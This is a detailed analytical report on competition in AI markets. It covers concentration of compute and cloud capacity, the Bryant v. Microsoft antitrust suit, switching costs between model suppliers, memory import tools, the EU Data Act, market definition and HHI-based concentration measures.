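TSMC does not sell a foundation model, so it has little to gain from withholding capacity from one chip designer to help another. A large customer might have more to gain, because a designer that reserved more manufacturing capacity or memory than it needed would leave its rivals with fewer chips to sell, even if theirs were better. An authority would struggle to prove that a designer had reserved too much, because a firm that expects demand to double has a legitimate reason to book early.

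### Cloud capacity

Most developers rent their compute, so data-centre owners matter as much to them as chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, largely because of its own TPU chips.

Some owners of computing capacity rent it to others, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded in May that the best-known developers do not use most of the world's AI computing capacity, which then totaled about 20 million H100 equivalents. It described its estimates as tentative and predicted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares would grow. For now, a developer with enough money can still outbid other users for capacity.

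According to Epoch AI, the amount of compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 in Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres. It rose from about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025.

A cloud provider that also develops models has to divide its computing capacity between its own products and its customers'. Google agreed to rent capacity to OpenAI in 2025, even though, as Reuters noted, the deal reduced Google's own supply of chips and helped its rivals. Providers lose revenue when they turn customers away, which is the main reason to doubt that they foreclose rivals as often as they could.

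### A worked case: *Bryant v. Microsoft*

In October 2025, eleven ChatGPT subscribers filed a proposed class action against Microsoft, but not OpenAI, in a California federal court. Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) accuses Microsoft of using its control over OpenAI's compute to raise the price of ChatGPT and lower its quality.

The alleged mechanism has four steps:

1. OpenAI agreed to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft also received 20% of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use its technology in competing products.
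2. ChatGPT's popularity surged from late 2022, and Microsoft refused to supply enough compute to meet the demand.
3. With less capacity to sell, OpenAI charged developers more per token and gave subscribers slower answers, tighter limits and delayed features.
4. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, faced a weaker rival and could charge more. In late 2023 Microsoft began selling a version for its office software at $30 per person a month.

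Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2024 that a lack of compute was delaying products. His statement is equally consistent with an ordinary chip shortage and with Microsoft deliberately limiting OpenAI's capacity. Records of how Microsoft divided its capacity between OpenAI, Copilot and other customers would help to distinguish the two.

Squeezing OpenAI could also cost Microsoft money. Suppose Microsoft lost its $20 share of revenue and another $10 of computing profit on each $100 of lost ChatGPT sales, but made $60 of profit on each $100 of extra Copilot sales. It would then gain only if more than half of the lost sales went to Copilot, rather than to Google, Anthropic or no one. This calculation leaves out Microsoft's investment of about $13 billion in OpenAI, which makes a squeeze less attractive. It also leaves out any price rise on ChatGPT's remaining sales, which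 makes a squeeze more attractive because Microsoft takes a fifth of the revenue.

To show that prices were inflated, the subscribers point to o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, and claim that OpenAI charged 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors in early 2025. They take the figures from a YouTube video by Theo Browne, a software developer. The list prices in the complaint give a much wider range:

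| Model | Developer | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | o1-pro's input price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | OpenAI | $150 | $600 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | $3 | $15 | 50 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | $1.10 | $4.40 | 136 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | $0.55 | $2.19 | 273 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | $0.10 | $0.40 | 1,500 |

The figure of 136 compares the prices of o1-pro and o3-mini, both OpenAI models. A shortage of compute cannot easily explain why o1-pro cost 136 times as much as o3-mini, which Browne considered better. The comparison also depends on choosing OpenAI's most expensive model and treating the cheaper ones as equivalent to it.

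Another problem is that the plaintiffs did not pay these prices. They paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, and those who subscribed in early 2023 were still paying that when they sued. They argue that OpenAI kept the fee constant but gave subscribers less for it. That could be true, but they would need evidence about speed, limits and features to prove it.

The subscribers' better evidence is that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens, on 10 June 2025, the same day Reuters reported that OpenAI would buy compute from Google. They call this a natural experiment. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient software for running the model. Microsoft had also announced in January that it was replacing exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so the restriction did not end all at once in June.

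Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the suit or send it to arbitration. In December 2025 it said the claims had no basis in fact and made no economic sense (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). At a hearing on 9 April 2026, its lawyers described the alleged injury as indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*).

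TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'* reports that Microsoft's lawyers said OpenAI alone sets subscription prices, and that the contract concerned cloud services while the alleged harm was in consumer AI. They also denied that the contract was the kind of horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, that is illegal per se. US courts condemn such agreements without examining their justification, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of a contract between a supplier and its customer. On arbitration, the subscribers replied that they had made no such agreement with Microsoft.

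Judge P. Casey Pitts has since refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Other claims presumably remain, since Law360 calls the suit "trimmed". At this stage a court normally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a legal claim, so the ruling does not establish whether Microsoft held back compute.

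Two weeks after the subscribers sued, Microsoft gave up its contractual right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which had not affected where OpenAI could buy compute.

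### Electricity

The chips in Epoch AI's January count needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. Electricity markets are regional, so a worldwide market share would mean little. A developer usually competes for power with others seeking a connection to the same grid, and can wait years for one. The demand is clustered, with 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

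Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every 10 months and its computing capacity every seven months, which implies that computing per watt at the largest site has risen by about 40% a year. Better chips therefore relieve some pressure on the grid, and a firm that can't get them needs more electricity for the same work.

Yew and Wen (2026) think China's rapid expansion of power capacity could help it narrow the gap with the US (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). So far power has not made up for weaker chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that the site can supply up to 286 megawatts to its computers but has only about 7% of the computing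 capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. They expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

A company can hurt rivals by reserving grid connections and generating equipment it does not yet need. But utilities and regulators control access to the grid, so changing the rules for the connection queue might fix the problem faster than an antitrust case.

### Data and staff

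No good measure of concentration exists for training data. Much of the text on the public web is open to any developer that can collect it, but some of the most useful material is on platforms owned by firms with their own models, such as Google's YouTube and Meta's social networks. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google gives itself privileged access to content. One concern is that YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on its videos while Google can use them.

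Licensing can widen access to data, as when Reddit licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. Reuters reported that Google pays about $60 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the leading developers spend on computing but a large sum for a start-up. An exclusive licence would be more worrying, because rivals could not obtain the same material at any price.

People add slowly to the stock of public human-written text, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can use models to generate synthetic data instead, but that takes compute, so a shortage of data increases their need for chips.

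Skilled staff are also scarce, but a developer cannot own them as it can own chips. California, where many leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can take their knowledge to a rival. British law is more permissive of such agreements, and a firm there can sometimes keep a departing researcher out of the market for months. Leading developers can also outbid smaller ones for staff, or hire most of a start-up's team instead of buying the company.

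Training a new researcher takes years, but a well-funded newcomer can assemble a team much faster, as xAI did in 2023. The newcomer also needs compute, because researchers who can't run experiments have a good reason to leave.

### Does scarcity solve itself?

High prices encourage firms to build more capacity and find substitutes, so critics of intervention argue that each shortage will end before an authority can finish a case. For example, developers had to wait for Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, but by January 2026 buyers had moved on to newer chips and the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, so an order to share out H100s fairly would have come too late to matter.

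But ownership of compute became more concentrated as supply grew. The five largest owners' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the amount added each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Cloud firms that own the chips can also use their money and long contracts to secure power or memory when those become scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, capacity was still tight enough that Anthropic paid a premium for short-term supply.

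Critics are right that an antitrust authority should not treat every shortage as an abuse. Contracts are more useful evidence, because exclusivity clauses and priority rights can deny a rival capacity even after supply has grown. Even a temporary denial can do permanent damage, since a start-up that waits 18 months for chips may run out of money before they arrive.

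## How hard is it for a customer to change models?

A developer that has secured chips, power and staff still has to win customers from the suppliers they already use. A switching cost is whatever a customer spends or loses by moving, including time and convenience. It is fairly low for a programmer who calls a model through an API and much higher for a company that has built AI agents into its systems. It is hard to measure for a person whose assistant remembers years of conversations.

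### What each customer would have to redo

A programmer can redirect requests to a new supplier in minutes, but the new model may give different answers. The maker of a contract-review application, for example, has probably reworded its prompts many times to suit one model. It would have to reword them again, run the new model on a few hundred sample contracts and check whether it misses clauses that the old one caught. If the application relies on a fine-tuned model hosted by the old supplier, its maker can usually take the training examples but not the model, and has to pay for fine-tuning again.

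Changing models takes more work for a company that uses agents. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the accounting system and the bank, and a new supplier has to pass a security review before the company grants that access. The agent's notes on past jobs may be stored in the old supplier's database. The company may also have promised to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider in return for a discount, and money spent on a model bought elsewhere doesn't count towards that minimum.

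A person can open an account with a rival assistant for free, but they lose what the old one had stored about them, such as details of their job, allergies or unfinished novel. They also have to break the habit of using the old assistant, which default placement on phones can strengthen.

### When does a move pay for itself?

Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for a model and a rival is 20% cheaper. Switching would save $2,000 a month, so if the move costs $30,000 in staff time, the firm breaks even after 30,000/2,000 = 15 months. In general, it breaks even after K/(sB) months, where K is the cost of moving, s is the share saved and B is the current monthly bill.

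The firm would need fifteen months to recover the $30,000 cost of switching, but a lead in price or quality often lasts only a few months. If the old supplier matched the rival's price after four months, the firm would have saved only $8,000 and be $22,000 worse off, so it stays. A rival with a four-month lead would have to be 75% cheaper for the firm to break even. Customers can therefore keep the same supplier even while the best model keeps changing.

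Changing suppliers costs less when the current supplier retires a model, because customers have to test a replacement anyway. If $20,000 of the $30,000 switching cost pays for work that an upgrade would also require, leaving costs only $10,000 extra, which the customer recovers in five months.

Routing software makes a bigger difference to this calculation. A router connects the firm's applications to several suppliers and translates each request into the right format. Suppose it cuts the cost of moving to $3,000, mostly for testing. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface, charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit, which adds $440 to the rival's $8,000 bill. The firm then saves $1,560 a month and breaks even in about two months, soon enough to profit from a four-month lead.

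A router also lets the firm move only its simple requests to another model and keep the hard ones on its current model. If simple requests account for $6,000 of a $10,000 bill and an open-weight model can handle them at a tenth of the price, the bill falls to $4,600 before fees.

Switching costs matter to authorities because they can give a supplier market power. Without a router, the firm in the example would gain from leaving in the first year only if its supplier charged at least $2,500 a month more than the rival. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on older economic research that predicts an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which suppliers charge little to attract customers and raise prices once leaving is costly. It argues that lock-in also weakens customers' pressure on suppliers to reduce risks, because a customer who finds a fault cannot credibly threaten to leave.

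### What usage data show

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what business customers do. It uses prices and daily token counts from OpenRouter's public pages, which covered more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, and Microsoft Azure records of which models each firm used between July 2023 and June 2025. Three of the four economists who wrote it work for Microsoft or Amazon.

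On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% over those two years. But most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their tokens to just one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. These figures count models, not suppliers, and nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. So a firm that used two OpenAI models counts as using more than one, while a firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud does not. In an earlier, preliminary analysis, *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that using several models was common among apps on OpenRouter, where doing so takes much less effort.

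To measure price sensitivity, Demirer and colleagues exploited the fact that several companies host the same open-weight model at different prices. They estimated

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + controls,

where the controls cover speed, delay, the length of text that the host accepts, the model's overall popularity that day and each host's lasting advantages. With all of these included, β is −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% gains about 12% more tokens. With controls for the date and the host's performance but not for the model, β is only −0.55, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

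That estimate is a poor guide to how readily customers change models, because a customer who changes hosts keeps the same model and prompts. OpenRouter's software also makes some of the choices. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, compares different models and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This figure understates the response to price because it doesn't separate price from quality. Customers' real willingness to change models for a lower price probably lies between the two estimates.

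Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again by December. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats the continued use of expensive closed models on OpenRouter as evidence of switching costs. But switching is easier there than almost anywhere else, so customers more likely see differences that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, privacy or support. Some customers do switch when the saving is large enough. The same paper mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

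When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Customers evidently changed models readily when they could stay with the same supplier. Demirer and colleagues also found little sign that suppliers were exploiting locked-in customers by charging higher list prices. Most closed models' list prices never changed after launch, and their successors often cost about the same.

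OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT or other assistants directly, companies that pay per employee, firms that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. They have also chosen a service designed for switching between models, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a bank or a hospital would behave.

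### What businesses and consumers said in 2026

Large companies are adding suppliers faster than they are replacing them. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026), Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed executives at 100 large companies on behalf of a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. They found that 81% were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11% of teams changed provider within a year. Dataiku, a software vendor, reports that 55% of chief information officers have switched models at least once, but that figure covers a longer period and may include upgrades from the same supplier.

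A second supplier restrains the first only if the customer can move work between them. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees with this in mind, and its data chief said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Most companies did not plan so carefully. For *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, the IBM Institute for Business Value asked 1,000 executives between February and April 2026 why they had several AI vendors. Fragmented organisation ranked first, and the wish to reduce risk and keep options open ranked last.

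In the same survey, 71% said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. At 57% of the companies, replacing a core model would require major untangling or a complete rebuild, and 56% would need at least six months to move their core AI systems to another vendor. IBM sells products that promise to reduce this dependence, so it benefits from answers that make switching look hard. Still, 75% of those who had actually switched or tried to switch in the past two years also called it difficult.

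Consumers seem freer to switch, at least those who are keen on AI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, mainly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their use, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months. The paper describes switching costs as "negligible", which goes further than its evidence, because people can open a second free account without giving up the first, and nearly 80% of respondents used AI every day. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a rival. Habit could explain that gap, but people who liked ChatGPT from the start also had less reason to leave.

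### What makes leaving easier?

Many suppliers now accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so programmers don't have to rewrite their code to switch. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, does something similar for the tools that agents use. A company that wants four models to work with ten tools may need 40 separate connections if there is no standard. A shared standard reduces that to 14, one for each model and each tool. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the applications around MCP still handle logins and model choice in their own ways.

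Models that share common formats can still behave differently, so a customer who switches still has to test the new model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that lock-in will persist where a company has built its product around one model's features or a fine-tuned version. However, large companies may be moving away from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that they increasingly rely on prompts and on routing tasks to different models, both of which are easier to move to another provider.

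The biggest change for consumers came in March 2026, when Anthropic added an import tool to Claude and gave free users its memory feature. New users were already arriving in unusual numbers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). ChatGPT already let users download their history before then, but few rivals could make good use of the file. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) therefore overstated the problem in January when it warned that people could not take their conversations to another developer. It suggested making dominant assistants provide full exports in a machine-readable form.

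Anthropic's tool for importing memories from another assistant is simple. Users get a prompt for making their old assistant list everything it remembers about them, then paste the answer into Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). Google launched a similar feature for Gemini, which Sanglaji's *Make the switch* presented as a way to avoid starting over. Gemini can also import a full chat history. Users must first download the file from ChatGPT or Claude, which may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

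A list pasted from the old assistant may omit things, and this method works only as long as that assistant produces the list when asked. Newcomers have good reason to build import tools, but a leading developer has little reason to make exports complete, which is the best argument for a legal duty to do so. EU data protection law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, which covers what they typed but not what the company inferred about them.

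The EU's Data Act has regulated how businesses leave a cloud provider since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. It may charge no more than its costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing. Providers of cloud software must also offer open interfaces and export customers' data in a machine-readable format.

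Lawmakers wrote the Act with ordinary cloud services in mind. Its definitions probably cover a model sold through an API, but it is less clear whether a customer could demand a copy of a fine-tuned model, because the Act protects providers' trade secrets. The Act also addresses some of the smaller costs. For example, a provider will soon be unable to charge a customer $4,500 to move 50 terabytes, at 9 cents a gigabyte. But a firm that still has $300,000 to spend under a cloud commitment could owe some or all of it, since the Act does not ban penalties for ending a contract early. The Act also cannot shorten the customer's own work. The executives in IBM's survey expected to need 145 days on average just to move their AI data.

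### Will agents tie customers down?

The OECD warns that agents could raise switching costs as companies build them more deeply into their IT systems, partly because the security they need may favour suppliers that sell both. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* adds technical reasons: suppliers define tools differently, store agents' memories on their own servers, and charge less for recently processed text kept in a cache. The cache is the weakest obstacle to switching, because a new supplier can usually rebuild it within the first few requests.

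Testing may be the biggest obstacle to changing models. If an agent completes a job in 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes 82% of jobs without a mistake. If the new model gets each step right 98% of the time, that falls to 67%. A difference too small to notice in a chatbot can make an agent much less reliable, so the company has to test the new model on whole jobs.

Agents also increase the savings from moving, because they use far more tokens. If they raise the firm's bill from $10,000 to $50,000 a month, a rival that is 20% cheaper saves it $10,000 a month instead of $2,000. Even if the cost of moving triples to $90,000, the move pays for itself in nine months instead of 15. Coding agents can do part of the work of moving, such as rewriting connections and running tests.

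No one has yet shown which effect is larger. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising but do not quantify them, and IBM's survey has no earlier results for comparison. The claim that switching costs are rising is most convincing for companies that let one supplier store their agents' memory and manage their access to other systems, and least convincing for those that handle both themselves and rent only the model.

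### What could an authority track?

An authority could start by measuring the switching rate, which is the share of customers, weighted by spending, whose main supplier is different from a year ago. It could leave out upgrades from the same supplier and report API customers, companies with agents and consumers separately. A low rate does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. Customers staying after a price rise or a long outage would be stronger evidence.

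A measure of how many customers use several suppliers should count only those who give a second supplier a minimum share of their use, or it will include every trial account. Based on the Azure data, 15% may be a suitable minimum. Contract length indicates how much business is open to rivals. If 70% of spending is under contracts with more than a year to run, a rival with a better model can win at most 30% of spending this year unless customers pay to leave early.

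Discounts tied to exclusivity can make even a small move expensive. Suppose a company buys $100,000 of model usage at list price from one supplier and gets 10% off everything if it buys from no one else. If it moved $20,000 of that work to a rival, it would lose the whole $10,000 discount. The rival would have to charge half price to match the old total of $90,000. An authority would need to see the contracts to find such terms, because they would not appear in a list of prices.

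## How concentrated is supply now, and which measures show it?

Besides how often customers switch, an authority needs to know how many suppliers they could switch to and how large each one is. Published estimates of the largest supplier's share range from 19% to about 65%. Most of the spread comes from whether the estimates count tokens, spending or website visits, whether they cover businesses or consumers, and whether they include open-weight models.

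### Where does the market end?

US authorities often define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test, explained in the Department of Justice's *Market Definition*. They imagine that one firm controls every product in a group and ask whether it would profit from a small but lasting price rise, often 5%. If too many customers would switch to products outside the group for the rise to be profitable, the group is too narrow, so they add substitutes and repeat the test.

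Suppose frontier models sell for $10 per million tokens and cost $4 to run. If one firm controlled all of them and raised the price to $10.50, it would earn $6.50 per million tokens instead of $6, so it could lose up to 0.50/6.50 = 7.7% of its sales before its profit fell. If customers would move more than 7.7% of their use to older or open-weight models, frontier models are not a separate market under the hypothetical monopolist test.

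The test needs adapting for free chatbots, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. An authority can instead ask whether the hypothetical monopolist would worsen other terms, for example by tightening usage limits.

A broad market can contain several narrow ones, and a merger that may substantially harm competition in any of them is unlawful. An authority can define a market around customers whom suppliers could target with higher prices, provided those customers couldn't avoid the increase by buying through someone else. Such targeting may be possible here because model developers negotiate individually with large companies and, as Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, buyers cannot store or resell tokens. It would not always work, because cloud marketplaces give some customers a second way to buy the same model. An authority can likewise limit a market to one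 country if suppliers can charge customers there more or if the country's laws rule out foreign models.

Courts can reject a market boundary that leaves out real rivals. In the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, the trial judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no monopoly in personal social networking once TikTok and YouTube counted as competitors. The FTC has appealed. *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, also describes a merger in which AI widened the market. In February 2026 the Justice Department unconditionally cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photo platforms, partly because it saw AI image generators as a growing constraint on them. The CMA cleared the deal only on condition that Shutterstock's editorial business went to another owner. The products help explain the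 difference, since an image generator can replace a stock picture of a handshake but not a photograph of yesterday's election.

The European Commission uses the category "general-purpose AI assistants" in its case about access to WhatsApp. But it has also proposed that Google share search data with AI chatbots, which Goodwin interprets as treating assistants as functional equivalents of search engines. The choice of market definition matters for OpenAI because ChatGPT leads among assistants but would be a challenger in a market that included Google Search.

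Usage data can help to define market boundaries. When a new model takes most of its users from a particular rival, the two are probably close substitutes. Fradkin found that some releases on OpenRouter mainly took demand from existing models, while others mainly attracted new users. A single market boundary is therefore unlikely to suit every model.

### From shares to the HHI

Once an authority has chosen a market, it can summarise the shares in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Five developers with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% score

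35² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 2,450.

When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. A merger of the two smallest developers, each with a 10% share, would therefore add 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points.

Now suppose the authority widens the market to include twenty smaller suppliers with 2% each. The original five firms now have 60% between them, and each one's share has shrunk by two-fifths even though the firms themselves haven't changed.

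| | Narrow market | Wide market |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the five developers | 35, 25, 20, 10, 10 | 21, 15, 12, 6, 6 |
| Other suppliers | None | 20 with 2% each |
| HHI before the merger | 2,450 | 962 |
| Increase if the two smallest of the five merge | 200 | 72 |
| HHI after the merger | 2,650 | 1,034 |
| Presumed unlawful in the US? | Yes | No |

The last row applies *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2023. The agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The companies can rebut the presumption with other evidence. According to The Global Legal Post, the agencies kept the guidelines under the second Trump administration, with the FTC's chairman citing the need for stability.

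A merger can also trigger the presumption if the combined firm would hold more than 30% of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points. In the wide market, a merger between the two largest developers would create a firm with a 36% share and raise the HHI by 630 points, to 1,592. That merger would trigger the presumption even though the resulting HHI is below 1,800.

The thresholds are policy choices and have changed before. Under the 2010 guidelines, the HHI had to exceed 2,500 and rise by more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The small merger in the narrow market adds exactly 200, so it would have fallen just short of the required increase.

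Because the HHI squares market shares, the largest suppliers account for most of the score. The twenty small suppliers hold 40% of the wide market but contribute only 80 of its 962 points, so an authority needs accurate share estimates for the largest firms but can use rough ones for the small firms. A market with n firms has an HHI of at least 10,000/n. Any market with five or fewer suppliers therefore scores at least 2,000 and is highly concentrated by the US definition, however fiercely they compete. Six equal firms score 1,667, which is below the US threshold.

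### What the OECD measures

Market-share data are hard to get, as the OECD acknowledges, so its researchers track what suppliers offer rather than what customers buy. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced two indicators, the AI Economic Frontier and a quality-adjusted price index, and the OECD updated both in June 2026.

Both rely on a database built from the public websites of cloud providers, with the method described in the OECD's *AIKoD data*. For each language model, the researchers collect the list price and average it across providers. They then combine the prices of input and output tokens in a formula that assumes three input tokens for every output token:

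price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × r.

The factor r adjusts for reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models generate before answering, which customers pay for but don't see. For a model without reasoning, r is 1, so one that charges $2 for input and $10 for output costs $4 per million tokens. If a model at the same rates generates three hidden tokens for each visible one, r should be 4 and the price $11.50. The OECD's written definition gives the inverse, visible tokens divided by all output tokens, which would make r a quarter and the price about $2.13. This is probably an error only in the description, but anyone reusing the data should check, because using the inverse would make reasoning models look cheaper than ordinary ones.

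Quality is a weighted average of benchmark scores that cover school-level questions, graduate-level questions, people's preferences between answers, and novel tasks. Each month, the researchers compare quality with price and keep the models that no other model beats on both. Imagine four models on sale:

| Model | Quality | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $10 | Yes |
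| B | 80 | $2 | Yes |
| C | 75 | $3 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 50 | $0.10 | Yes |

Model D is the weakest of the four but still qualifies because it is the cheapest. A developer can therefore be on the AI Economic Frontier without having a frontier model in the usual sense. The number of developers on the OECD's frontier has risen from two to eight in three years, but some may be there because of cheap models that could never compete with the best.

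The OECD counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models rose from 22 to 453. In their 2025 analysis, André and colleagues found five or six developers alternating at the frontier and about ten more close behind. Cheaper and better models replaced about 30% of frontier models each month, which implies that a model stayed at the frontier for a little over three months on average. This rate measures turnover among models, so it includes cases where a developer replaces its own model and loses no customers.

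The OECD's price index adjusts for quality, so a model that performs better at an unchanged price counts as a price cut. The index fell nearly 80% over 27 months, or about half each year. Other researchers report much larger declines. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold, and Du finds a 600-fold drop between GPT-3 in 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Much of the gap is probably because these figures compare an expensive early model with the cheapest later one that matches or beats it, while the OECD's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

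Du also finds that prices have fallen unevenly. They halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but flagship prices follow no steady downward trend. Customers who always buy the newest model may have saved very little. Demirer and colleagues found earlier that the average price, weighted by use, had stayed roughly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell.

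Agents use more tokens than chatbots, which can cancel the saving from lower prices. After an 80% price cut, a task that needs five times as many tokens costs the same as before, and one that needs twenty times as many costs four times as much. A company may still be better off, since the agent does work that a chatbot couldn't, but a falling price index does not prove that the company is paying less.

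Some gaps affect the measurement of competition more directly. The database uses list prices, so it misses the discounts that large customers negotiate. It covers some Chinese providers poorly because of access restrictions, and it excludes models that developers have not released publicly. It also gives a developer with no customers the same weight as OpenAI. The OECD sells no AI products, but it takes much of its price and benchmark data from Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm.

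### Shares of what?

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the HHI to every stage of AI supply and gives the lowest estimate of concentration. The paper puts the HHI for model use at about 1,150 and the largest supplier's share at 19%. Both figures count only activity on OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy.

Usage shares also change quickly. Open-weight models had about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, but by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for about 66% of activity, according to Akimitsu. For a US agency or contractor that cannot use Chinese models, about two-thirds of this apparently competitive market is unavailable. Without those models, a supplier with 10% of all activity would have about 29% of the remainder, and its contribution to the HHI would rise from 100 points to about 865.

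An average across all uses can also hide concentration. If one developer supplied every translator and another supplied every programmer, each market would score 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, but the two combined at equal size would score 5,000. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that, in OpenRouter's token counts for 2025, a few commercial suppliers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health-related tasks, while other uses were less concentrated.

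Among open-weight models, concentration has fallen. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models generated more than half of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, according to *State of AI*, and a year later no model had more than 25%. Tokens were divided less evenly among developers than among models. Over that year, DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as Alibaba's Qwen family. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that the concentration of downloads from Hugging Face also began to fall steeply in early 2024. Downloads are a poor guide to sales, though, because a copy that a hobbyist tries and abandons counts as much as one that serves a million customers.

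Du gives a much higher HHI than Akimitsu for paid use of models, though Du's figure also fell, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du calls the latest HHI moderately concentrated, which was correct under the 2010 guidelines but is not under the current ones. It is also unclear where the shares come from, since the three datasets Du describes cover prices, training costs and model characteristics rather than sales.

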